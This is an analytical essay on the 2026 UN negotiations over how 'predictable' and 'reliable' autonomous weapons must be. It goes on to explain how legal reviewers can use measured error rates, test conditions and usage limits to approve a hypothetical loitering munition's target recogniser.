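| Chair's suggestions, August 2026 | Predictable and reliable operation; predictable, explainable and traceable functioning and effects |
| Revised draft, 3 September 2026 | "Adequately reliable" operation; predictability and traceability with no adverb; "explainable" dropped |

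From December onwards, these were all recommendations, worded as things that states "should" ensure. The prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate was worded as a rule.

### Whether anyone knows what "predictable" means

The group held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. Speech-recognition software produced the transcripts in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), and for some speeches it transcribed an interpreter, so quotations may differ slightly from what delegates said.

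On 2 September, Russia said that it still did not understand exactly what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how anyone would apply them. It offered to help define the terms but would not accept them undefined. India was willing to work on "predictable" and "reliable" but had reservations about "traceable" and "explainable", because it did not know what they would require of a weapon's designers. China wanted to delete every term except "reliable", arguing that countries' circumstances differ and that each should regulate such matters itself.

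Pakistan gave the fullest reply. The draft required people to judge, from a weapon's anticipated effects, whether using it would be lawful. Pakistan argued that they can do this only if the system is predictable, meaning they can anticipate how it will behave, and reliable, meaning it behaves that way consistently. Traceability and explainability are needed later, when investigators work out what happened and who was responsible. Brazil, Ireland and the ICRC supported this reasoning.

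Britain took a middle position, according to the United Nations transcript of that afternoon. It said "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning but are widely used technical terms. It understood "traceable" to mean that the data and logic behind an AI system's output can be reconstructed, and thought "explainable" alone could cover that.

The next day, according to the United Nations transcript, a speaker from Nottingham University proposed definitions. Reliability would mean the "probability of correct function" of the weapon and its anticipated effects. Predictability would mean reliably anticipating the weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance "under foreseeable conditions of use".

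These definitions supply nearly all the parts of a probabilistic bound. They treat reliability as a probability and tie predictability to conditions, much as the ICRC distinguished the two in 2019. They would still need to specify which error to count, per what unit, and with what confidence. The word "foreseeable" would also cause disputes, because enemy deception is foreseeable in general but seldom in detail.

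Defining the terms would answer Russia's stated objection but might not produce agreement. Under Nottingham's definition, a maker could call a recogniser predictable if tests showed how often it erred in stated conditions. A government that wanted to know which vehicles the weapon would attack by mistake would reject that claim, even if it accepted the test results.

### Perfect prediction and the missing adverb

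In den Bosch had removed "adequately" from the August wording because some delegations found it ambiguous, but several others wanted it back. Türkiye said that "absolute predictability is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems", and feared that "predictable" alone would require a guarantee nobody could give. France similarly said that weapons that use machine learning may be impossible to explain fully. Britain wanted "sufficiently" before "predictable". Singapore supported either adverb, noting that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what standard of predictability and reliability the text required.

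In its own statement, the Emirates accepted the aim of an "appropriate level" of both, but said that predictability, traceability and explainability had no agreed technical or legal definition and should not become absolute technical requirements. It was concerned instead with whether those in charge understood the weapon well enough to make informed decisions and obey the law.

Australia similarly suggested that weapons should be sufficiently or adequately predictable and explainable to inform human judgement and to ensure that their effects comply with the laws of war. Naming these purposes is more useful than saying "sufficiently" or "adequately" alone, because it gives people something to measure adequacy against. For example, a regional error rate might be adequate for deciding whether to buy a munition but not for deciding whether to launch it.

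Norway thought the adverb unnecessary, because nobody reading the text in good faith would take "predictable" to mean certain, but it was willing to consider one. Pakistan later said that it was not seeking absolute predictability either. So there was little disagreement that a weapon could be lawful despite some uncertainty. Singapore had already told the group that the legal standard is prospective and "not of perfect prediction", according to the United Nations transcript of 1 September. Singapore cited ICRC commentaries under which a weapon is assessed by its normal, intended or expected use.

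Israel wanted "anticipated" removed from the prohibition as well as the adverb, because the unexpected often happens in battle. It argued that the law requires reasonable efforts to assess expected harm to civilians from the information available before an attack, and does not separately require that a weapon's effects be possible to anticipate. This is persuasive for surprises that no reasonable effort would have revealed, but less so for a recogniser that nobody has tested in fog, where the information is missing because someone decided not to collect it.

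A speaker for Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security took the opposite view of the law, accepting that the laws of war do not list predictability as a separate requirement but calling it an implicit operational necessity. Commanders must take precautions and weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and they can do neither without foreseeing the effects of an attack. On this view, deleting "predictability" from the text would not remove the obligation. The speaker suggested writing the substance into other paragraphs, such as by asking states to keep operational logs detailed enough to review how a weapon had functioned.

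### The American position

The United States objected to the paragraph's structure as well as its vocabulary. It told the group on 2 September that the laws of war contain no abstract requirement to understand a weapon, and that any measure on testing or predictability should be tied to existing rules on attacks. It proposed replacement text under which states would, "as appropriate", ensure that people could understand a weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects and use it in compliance with those rules. States would do this by running tests, including simulations, to assess the reliability of the weapon, including its functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets.

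This proposal kept reliability and anticipated effects but left out "predictable", "traceable" and "explainable". It would have covered the recogniser's error rate fairly directly, because that rate measures how reliably the munition identifies targets. On 3 September, after seeing the revised draft, the United States said it would prefer to delete the sentence containing the disputed terms. It was still willing to develop the concepts but expected this to take "quite a bit more work". Israel supported the deletion.

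This position is in some tension with Directive 3000.09, which already requires American weapons to function as anticipated against an adapting enemy. But a government can, without contradicting itself, impose a policy on its own forces and refuse to describe it as international law. It can revise the policy or waive parts of it, whereas agreed international wording is harder to change and gives other states a standard for judging its weapons.

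Ireland and the ICRC replied that restating existing law was never the group's only purpose. Both pointed to Amended Protocol II, the mines treaty that sets numerical limits on self-destruct failures, as a precedent for rules that go beyond the general law. Ireland noted that the protocol contains engineering parameters that general law does not clearly prescribe. In the debate on this paragraph, nobody suggested an equivalent parameter for target recognition.

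### What a test should resemble

The argument about testing attracted less attention but matters more to anyone who has to express a weapon's predictability as a probability. The December text had called for "realistic simulations" of use in operational environments. By August the chair had removed "realistic" because delegations could not agree on what it meant. Ireland, Australia and Mexico wanted the word back, and Ireland warned that purely virtual simulations would not show how a weapon performs in varied, changing situations. Russia proposed a shorter text that referred to simulations "in the operational environment", while Brazil cautioned against any wording that might suggest testing the weapons in real operations.

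As a compromise, the ICRC proposed simulations that "to the extent feasible, are representative of" the expected operational environment and can assess the weapon's performance there. Singapore, Belgium, India and Panama supported it. Utrecht University's speaker suggested testing in "representative and anticipated operational environments", and worried that an earlier deletion of the word "variable" would let states test in too narrow a range of environments.

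"Representative" is the most statistical word anyone proposed for the paragraph, but it can mean two things. It can mean that a simulation's roads, crops and vehicles look like those in the region. In the statistical sense, the simulation must also contain them in the right proportions. Suppose the munition errs mostly on tractors, which make up 30% of civilian traffic at harvest but 3% in the simulation. The measured error rate may then be far too low, even if the images are perfect.

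The phrase "to the extent feasible" reflects a real limit, because nobody can sample traffic from a war that has not begun. But it also permits the omissions that matter most. Filming refugees on an enemy's roads is hardly ever feasible, so a state could leave them out of its tests and still meet the wording. If states had to record what their tests left out, a commander could at least see that the munition's tests had not included refugee convoys.

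### The September compromise

The revised draft of 3 September was meant as a compromise. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning, In den Bosch said he knew that some delegations did not regard the terms as agreed legal language, while many others attached great importance to them. The new version applied "adequately" only to "reliable", moved "predictable" to the second half of the sentence beside "traceable", and dropped "explainable".

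Türkiye pointed out that the result was odd. The text now required only adequate reliability but left predictability unqualified, even though several delegations considered predictability impossible to guarantee. Nottingham University's speaker found it unclear what "adequately reliable" required. Pakistan, Austria, Peru, Chile and Stop Killer Robots regretted the loss of "explainable", and a group of states resisted the American request to delete the whole sentence. With the session due to end the next day, the chair set the paragraph aside for further work.

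The parties settled the remaining wording and adopted the final report by consensus late on 4 September. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes the Dutch foreign minister's announcement that 128 states had agreed. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye had stated for the record earlier that day its understanding that the elements neither create new legal obligations nor expand existing ones.

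In den Bosch presented the report to a preparatory committee the following week. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, he said its measures for reducing risk rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects in different circumstances. A commander might meet that requirement with test results, limits on the area of attack, or both.

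The report asked the November Review Conference to endorse the elements and decide by consensus how the work should continue. Austria wanted a mandate to negotiate a protocol, and complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. Russia wanted the expert group to continue and saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or prohibitions. Britain and China each favoured a further mandate that all parties could accept. Because the decision required consensus, any party could block a negotiating mandate, which would also block any early attempt to define "adequately" numerically.

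### What "adequately" leaves to each state

A standard qualified by an adverb such as "adequately" does not require a weapon to be perfect. A single wrongful attack would not prove that the munition had failed the standard, just as a single shell landing outside the expected area does not prove that a gun is inaccurate. The adverb also implies that someone has to assess the weapon, because a state that has never tested its recogniser has no basis for calling it adequate. And it allows the standard to vary with the danger, so a munition for use over open sea need not meet the same standard as one for use over a town.

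The term "adequately reliable" does not settle how much error is too much, so two governments could truthfully apply it to weapons held to different standards. Suppose both judge a munition by the chance that it attacks any civilian vehicle on a flight that passes 20 of them. One accepts a chance of 1 in 20, the other only 1 in 100. If errors are independent, the first government needs an error rate of at most about 0.26% per vehicle, and the second about 0.05%. To show this with 95% confidence, the first must test the munition on 1,169 civilian vehicles without a wrongful attack, and the second on 5,962.

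The two states would probably also count different errors and test in different conditions. If neither published its choices, other states could not tell a demanding standard from a lax one.

Diplomats could reduce this problem without agreeing on a number. A text could let each state set its own acceptable error rate but require it to record that rate, what it counted as an error, the confidence level and the test conditions. States would keep some of this secret, since an enemy could exploit a weakness such as a munition that fails in fog. But even a confidential record would give a state's own legal reviewers something definite to check and make it harder for officials to lower the standard after a bad strike.

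## Whether legal reviewers can use error rates

After a state records its acceptable error rate, test conditions and results, someone still has to decide their legal implications. In countries bound by Article 36, legal reviewers do this before a weapon enters service. They have long used test results, including accuracy figures for guns and bombs. An error rate for a learned weapon is similar evidence, but it is enough to settle only some of the questions in a review.

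### What a reviewer has to decide

According to Buchan, reviewers usually start by looking for a treaty that bans or restricts the kind of weapon under review. If they find none, they apply the general rules for all weapons. One forbids weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, which concerns the warhead more than the recogniser. Another forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, which the International Court of Justice described in 1996 as "incapable of distinguishing between civilian and military targets". In *Algorithmic fog of war*, Kwik and van Engers (2021) also include weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military target and weapons whose effects nobody can control.

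A loitering munition that attacks 90% of the military vehicles it sees and at most 1% of the civilian ones distinguishes between them, at least in test conditions. The reviewer therefore mostly has to determine whether its use would be unlawful in some circumstances. If so, the reviewer can approve the weapon with conditions. In Buchan's example, a reviewer could clear an autonomous incendiary weapon for use against buildings and empty vehicles but not against people.

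Three rules on attacks depend heavily on the situation, so armed forces usually leave commanders to apply them. Distinction requires attackers to direct attacks only at lawful targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do what is feasible to reduce that harm. When software picks the targets, it takes over part of this work, and the reviewer has to check whether it can do that part.

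The lawyers Damian Copeland and Lauren Sanders want reviewers to examine each function of a weapon that involves the state's legal duties, such as telling lawful targets from unlawful ones, and to consider what standard the machine must meet. Testers can then measure the weapon against that standard. This works well for recognising tanks, because people can label the test images correctly. Proportionality is harder to test this way, because people don't agree on how many civilian deaths would be excessive for destroying a bridge.

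### The test results reviewers already use

Buchan says reviewers need to understand test results, computer models, ballistics data and technical specifications, and, for AI, how developers trained the system. For shells, bombs and missiles, the figures typically cover how often and how far the weapon misses and how large an area it affects. According to the ICRC's 2006 guide, a state buying a weapon must do its own review rather than simply rely on the view of the seller or another government. Buchan quotes an earlier warning that sellers "may well make impressive assertions concerning accuracy, effects, or even legality".

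*Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) distinguishes three separate processes in the United States. Lawyers ask whether anyone could use the weapon lawfully, senior officials check autonomous weapons against Directive 3000.09, and testers establish what the weapon can do. All three processes draw on the same evidence, so a well-documented bound on the error rate could serve them all.

Buchan's main example is an unmanned vehicle that carries a machine gun and selects its own targets. Tests show that it distinguishes combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but far less accurately at high speed, on unstable ground and in bad weather. The reviewer can give commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only where they can do so lawfully. Buchan thinks reviewers should generally advise commanders on how to use a complicated weapon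 lawfully, as well as approve or reject it.

The example has most of the parts of a probabilistic bound, but no numbers. "Accurately" could mean that the vehicle fires at one civilian in 1,000 or one in 20, and commanders could not tell how much less accurate it becomes in bad weather. An error rate for each condition would make the checklist more useful.

Buchan is nevertheless wary of relying on test results alone. Without a technical explanation of why a weapon distinguishes so well, its record "may be more luck than judgement". A recogniser may do well because the testers happened to draw easy cases, though the confidence level limits the chance of being misled in this way.

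A recogniser may also give the right answers for the wrong reasons, like the radar network that could identify vehicles from the ground around them. More trials in the same scenes would not reveal this fault. In the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026), William Boothby, a former deputy director of legal services in Britain's Royal Air Force, asks whether good test results can justify using a system that might have this fault and later make disastrous mistakes.

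Kwik and van Engers go further and conclude that fully opaque AI, which offers no way to interpret its decisions, is inconsistent with states' obligations under the laws of war. They want developers to build in explanations before a weapon enters service. They recognise that this could reduce performance, because developers often choose opaque models to do better on hard tasks in messy surroundings. The loss may be smaller than it seems, since *Combat Code Compliance* (Afina, 2024), a doctoral thesis on the laws of war and AI targeting, cites a survey of methods that can make some models easier to interpret without losing accuracy.

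Kwik (2025) points out in *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* that explanations can also be wrong or misleading. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence that an explanation is true. If the maker says the network relies on gun turrets, testers can cover the turrets in some images and the background in others, and see which change reduces accuracy. An explanation that passes such checks could reveal the tractor fault before an army uses the weapon, which a single error rate could not do.

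### A law without numbers

The laws of war do not specify how often a weapon may make mistakes. In 2019, the ICRC said that how predictable and reliable a weapon must be is a crucial question to which these laws give no clear answer. The required certainty is expressed in words rather than numbers. The Yugoslavia tribunal used the standard of "reasonable belief" that a target is lawful, while at least two states' rules of engagement require "reasonable certainty". Additional Protocol I requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a person is a civilian, but Britain and France have said that this applies only to "substantial doubt", according to Afina.

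Afina argues that a single required percentage is neither possible nor desirable, because states accept different risks and can use AI in many ways. In one example from the thesis, a classifier identifies a person as a combatant with 80% confidence, which leaves a 20% chance of attacking someone the law protects. But armed forces could hardly operate if they needed 100% certainty, so Afina concludes that doubt does not always prohibit an attack. Each state should clarify in its own reviews how much risk of error it will accept, while remembering that the law's purpose is to protect civilians.

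That conclusion is reasonable, but the example treats the classifier's score as the actual probability that an identification is correct. The US Air Force's experimental recogniser was far less accurate than its scores suggested, so a reviewer needs test results that show how often identifications with a given score are correct.

The share of correct identifications also depends on what else is on the road. Suppose a state interprets "reasonable certainty" as a minimum share of the munition's attacks that must hit military vehicles. If the munition attacks 90% of the military vehicles it sees and 1% of the civilian ones, the traffic must contain at least this many military vehicles:

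| Share of attacks that must hit military vehicles | Military vehicles needed per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 43 |
| 95% | 175 |
| 99% | 524 |

A reviewer who adopts the 95% standard can therefore approve the munition only for roads where more than one vehicle in six is military. Reconnaissance staff can check whether a road meets this condition.

Boothby expects governments to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and suggests that they may need to prescribe a threshold for each use of AI, which testers would then apply. On a scale of zero to ten, a decision to use a nuclear weapon might require a ten, and other uses of force a high or very high score. But a score out of ten has no unit, and two testers could give the same munition different scores. A threshold would be easier to apply if it were stated as a maximum rate for a specific type of error.

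Kwik and van Engers also urge states to consider what quantitative standard would be acceptable. They say a weapon is unlawful if there is "more than a remote possibility" that it will behave unforeseeably, but that the law does not require perfect accuracy and an isolated malfunction does not make a weapon unlawful. Whether 1% counts as remote depends on the unit. A 1% chance of error per civilian vehicle might seem remote, but it becomes an 18% chance of at least one error on a flight past 20 of them.

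Error rates can be useful to legal reviewers even though the law sets no threshold for them. Commanders already have to decide whether civilian harm would be "excessive" without a number in the law. Reviewers still have to make that kind of judgement when they have an error rate, but recording the rate lets a second reviewer see how much risk the first one accepted.

### Comparing the weapon with soldiers

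One proposal is that an autonomous weapon should perform at least as well as a trained human operator. This would give reviewers a basis for setting a threshold, but they would need to know how often trained people attack civilians by mistake. As Wallach warned, such figures are hard to collect, and the reported comparison between soldiers and Project Maven does not include them.

An army could measure part of this itself by showing the same recordings of civilian vehicles to its crews and to the recogniser. Suppose the crews wrongly choose to attack 2% of the vehicles and the recogniser 1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, with a 5% risk of concluding that the recogniser is better when the two are equally good, the army would need recordings of about 1,800 different vehicles. The test would probably understate the crews' error rate in combat, because people watching recordings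 are not exhausted or under fire.

Many human errors also happen away from the screen. In October 2015, an American aircraft attacked a hospital run by the charity Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan. Afina recounts that the hospital was on the American no-strike list, but the crew could not access it from the aircraft. They sent the hospital's coordinates to an airbase that could, and nobody there checked them before the attack. Comparing only a gunner's eyesight with a camera would miss such a failure. A fair comparison would cover every step from choosing the area to authorising the strike, both with and without the munition.

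Boothby accepts that people make mistakes, but argues that others can identify, understand and learn from those mistakes. When an AI makes a mistake, Boothby argues, investigators may not find the cause in time, or at all. The Kunduz case supports the claim about people, since investigators could trace what had gone wrong. The claim about AI is weaker if a munition transmits its images before each strike. Engineers can then run the images through the network again and retrain it on its mistakes, even if they never learn exactly why it made them.

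The munition would not be lawful merely because it performed as well as soldiers. If a state knew a cheap way to halve the munition's errors, the duty to take feasible precautions would arguably require the state to use it, however badly soldiers performed.

### The legal consequences of knowing the rate

A government that knows its munition may attack 1% of civilian vehicles cannot easily call such an attack unforeseeable. This could seem to penalise states for testing their weapons, but the figure also helps a commander comply with the law.

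Consider a munition that passes 20 civilian vehicles before it meets one military vehicle. If errors are independent and occur at exactly 1%, it has an 18% chance of attacking a civilian vehicle and a 74% chance of attacking the military one. If it passes 200 civilian vehicles first, the chances are 87% and 12%. A commander weighing proportionality can see that the expected harm has risen almost fivefold, while the expected military advantage has fallen to about a sixth of what it was.

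Proportionality may not be the right rule for these mistakes, because it concerns civilian harm from attacks on military targets. If the attack is the launch of the munition against enemy vehicles on a road, a mistaken strike on a civilian van is arguably part of the incidental harm. If each strike is a separate attack, the van was the object of the attack, and the legal question is whether the attacker did enough to verify that it was a lawful target. No military advantage could then justify knowingly attacking the van. A reviewer needs to decide what counts as the attack before telling commanders how to use the error rate.

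Lawyers also disagree about honest mistakes, as Afina explains. During the 1999 Kosovo war, NATO aircraft hit a convoy of Albanian refugees between Djakovica and Prizren. The Yugoslavia tribunal brought no charges because "neither the aircrew nor their commanders displayed the degree of recklessness" required. That conclusion depended on the precautions they had taken, and the same reasoning could apply to a learned weapon.

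Launching a munition with a known error rate of 1% would not be criminal in itself. A commander can use the figure to keep the munition away from busy roads, a precaution that would be harder to take without it. But if a commander knows that the munition attacks tractors with trailers and sends it over farm depots at harvest, judges may infer that civilians were the target, as they did in the case against Martić.

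Avoiding tests would be a poor defence, since Kwik reports that many commentators consider it a clear violation of the laws of war to deploy a "black box" system without trying to understand it. Afina describes another risk, that a commander will treat a system known to be right at most 80% of the time as if it were always right. The review should therefore express the error rate as consequences, such as how many mistaken attacks to expect in 100 flights over a particular road.

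### Whether lawyers can judge the statistics

Buchan says reviewers must have a "good grasp" of the weapon and work closely with technology experts, but need not be experts themselves. The ICRC's guide likewise recommends drawing on legal, military, medical, technical and environmental expertise. For AI, Buchan puts a heavy burden on the technical experts, who must satisfy the reviewers that a system is explainable, predictable and secure. If they cannot, the reviewers may have to restrict or reject the system. Buchan doubts that a commander and legal adviser in the field could review such a system properly, since they may have no access to the experts.

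A lawyer can find many weaknesses in a statistical claim without doing any calculations. If a maker reports no errors on 3,000 images, the lawyer can ask how many different vehicles they show, who chose the vehicles, how many versions of the network the maker tried, and which kinds of vehicle or weather were missing. If the images all came from 30 clips of the same six vans, that should be enough to stop the review. Lawyers still need a statistician, preferably one who does not work for the maker, to work out what ceiling on the error rate the evidence supports.

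States usually keep their legal reviews secret, which makes mistakes harder to catch. Buchan notes that secrecy can lead to inconsistent reviews and to doubts about whether states carry them out rigorously. A government could reduce the problem by having a second statistician, cleared to see the data, repeat the calculation without seeing the first one's answer.

Boothby says that testers must have a complete list of the factors that can make an AI system perform badly, including hacking, bias and corrupted software, and must test for all of them. He says they must also check that the system reliably alerts its operator when it is not working as designed. These checks are worthwhile, but nobody can complete the list for a learned recogniser. Kwik and van Engers cite a warning from computer scientists that no one can list every scenario in which a complex system may fail. Testers would be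 more honest if they also reported what they had not tested.

Wood and Hamilton want advisers on law and military operations to work inside defence companies during development. Testing a new version can take longer than building the next one, and a fault that reviewers find at the end may require expensive changes to every version built on the faulty one. An adviser could warn engineers early that they have no images of military ambulances, or that they are measuring the wrong error.

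But the companies would decide whether to seek the advice, and the advice would not reduce the number of trials that a bound requires. If an army retrains the recogniser every two weeks, a 1% ceiling on its error rate still requires at least 299 suitable vehicles each time. The advisers should also not be the people who later approve the weapon, because they may find it hard to criticise choices they helped to make.

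### Reviews that continue after approval

American policy requires a legal review of every new or modified weapon, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. States differ on how large a modification must be to require a review. Britain requires a further review for any change in a system's use or capability, while Buchan would require one only for a material change. Under Buchan's approach, making a drone lighter to save fuel would not require a further review, but adapting defensive software to attack enemy networks would.

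Retraining a recogniser is harder to classify, because the recogniser's purpose stays the same but the vehicles the weapon attacks may change. Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve a weapon again if changes to its algorithms, mission, operating environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures take it substantially outside the earlier approval. New tests can help show whether retraining has taken the weapon that far, as long as they include unfamiliar conditions. Networks trained in the same way can score similarly in familiar conditions but very differently in unfamiliar ones, as Rainey and colleagues found with radar images.

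Kwik points out that a rule triggered by changes will miss a fault that was there from the start. In a hypothetical example, autonomous drones kill several civilians during a month-long operation because the patterns on local traditional clothing confuse the recogniser when seen from a particular angle. The testers had included typical regional clothing but had not tested it from that angle. Neither the drones nor the environment has changed since the review, although people now know more about them.

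In this example, several platoons each see what looks like an isolated accident, and nobody combines their reports. Kwik thinks soldiers in the field probably could not have identified the pattern and angle, but that combined reports would have shown a link with local civilians before the month was over. The later deaths were preventable, though the first might not have been.

Kwik therefore proposes iterative review, in which a state treats every approval as provisional, collects information as the weapon is used and changes the conditions when it learns of a new danger. Reviewers might, for example, ban the drones in regions where people wear such clothing. Belgium's rules already require another review if relevant new information appears. Kwik acknowledges that current law probably does not require reviews to continue after a state adopts a weapon, and that the process would be expensive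 and too slow for a one-month operation. Commanders would also have to monitor results themselves, but armed forces often check whether they destroyed a target without looking closely at the harm to civilians.

A simple calculation can help to decide when to investigate. If a region has 20 equally common kinds of civilian vehicle and the munition's errors fall on them at random, two wrongful attacks would hit the same kind one time in 20, and three would do so one time in 400. Suspending flights after two such attacks on the same kind of vehicle would therefore be sensible, since the pattern is unlikely to arise by chance and a false alarm causes only some delay. Waiting until the overall error rate had clearly exceeded 1% would result in many more victims.

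Weapons that keep learning in use are harder to review. The ICRC says that a review done before such a weapon enters service would, in effect, become invalid once the weapon was deployed. Kwik considers this concern overstated, because changing individual numbers in a network does not fundamentally alter its behaviour. But the ICRC is closer to the truth about statistical guarantees, because the weapon no longer uses the network that was tested in the trials.

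A state might still approve a learning weapon if the review covered everything the weapon could learn before the next review. Designers would have to restrict the learning, for example by letting the weapon improve its aim at moving vehicles but not lower the score required for it to attack. Freezing the recogniser between reviews is much simpler.

### The loitering munition under review

Suppose an army wants to use the munition against enemy supply columns on country roads. The maker's test results support the 1% ceiling with 95% confidence, but only for summer days over farmland in one region, when no one tries to deceive the munition. The tests also show that it attacks 90% of the military vehicles it sees. The reviewer finds that no treaty specifically bans the munition, that its warhead raises no special concern, and that the tests show it is not indiscriminate by nature.

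The reviewer then applies the army's risk policy, which in this example allows at most a 10% chance of attacking a civilian vehicle on any flight and requires 95% of attacks to hit military vehicles. If the chance of attacking each civilian vehicle is 1%, a flight may pass no more than ten of them, because the chance of at least one error cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. This holds even if the errors are not independent, provided the road carries the same mix of civilian traffic as in the tests. If the munition would pass 60 civilian vehicles an hour, the crew must set it to stop searching after ten minutes.

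The 95% requirement means that more than one vehicle in six must be military. Together, these two limits rule out sending the munition to search farmland for a few lorries. They allow an attack on a column if recent reconnaissance shows that few civilians are using the road.

A review covers the weapon's normal or expected use, which in war includes use against an enemy who disguises vehicles, so the reviewer cannot simply accept the maker's condition that there be no deception. Buchan suggests several restrictions for AI systems that reviewers cannot fully trust, including direct human control throughout their use. The reviewer could require a person to confirm each target wherever the army expects disguises. The army would then also have to keep the munition out of areas where the enemy can jam its communications.

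The approval might then include the following conditions:

| Decision | Reason |
|---|---|
| Use only by day, in summer, over the tested region | The test vehicles came from these conditions |
| No use in fog or over towns | The tests included too few such cases, or none |
| No use on roads where military ambulances travel | The 1% ceiling covers only civilian vehicles |
| At most ten civilian vehicles per flight | The army accepts a 10% chance of a wrongful attack |
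| More than one vehicle in six must be military | The army requires 95% of attacks to hit military vehicles |
| A person confirms each target where the army expects disguises | The tests did not include deception |
| New review after retraining, a change of camera or new enemy tactics | The results apply to one system in stated conditions |
| Suspension after two wrongful attacks on the same kind of vehicle | The recogniser may have a fault that the tests missed |

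The reviewer excludes fog because nobody has shown that the munition performs well in it, not because tests have shown that it performs badly. The maker can ask the reviewer to lift the restriction after further tests. The reviewer should also tell commanders that the calculated limits depend on a ceiling produced by a method that can fail up to 5% of the time.

Reviewers cannot tell from the error rate whether a particular attack is lawful. The munition might meet every condition and correctly identify an army lorry, but if the lorry is parked beside a crowded market, the attack could still cause excessive harm to civilians. The attack could also be unlawful if the soldiers in the lorry were surrendering or the commander had a more precise weapon available. Conversely, a mistaken strike on a van could break no rule if the commander had taken all feasible precautions.

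Boothby writes in an article for the Lieber Institute that commanders are entitled to assume that the weapons their state issues to them are lawful, within any limits the review sets. A commander using the munition therefore need not repeat the tests, but must still find out who is on the road and decide whether to launch.
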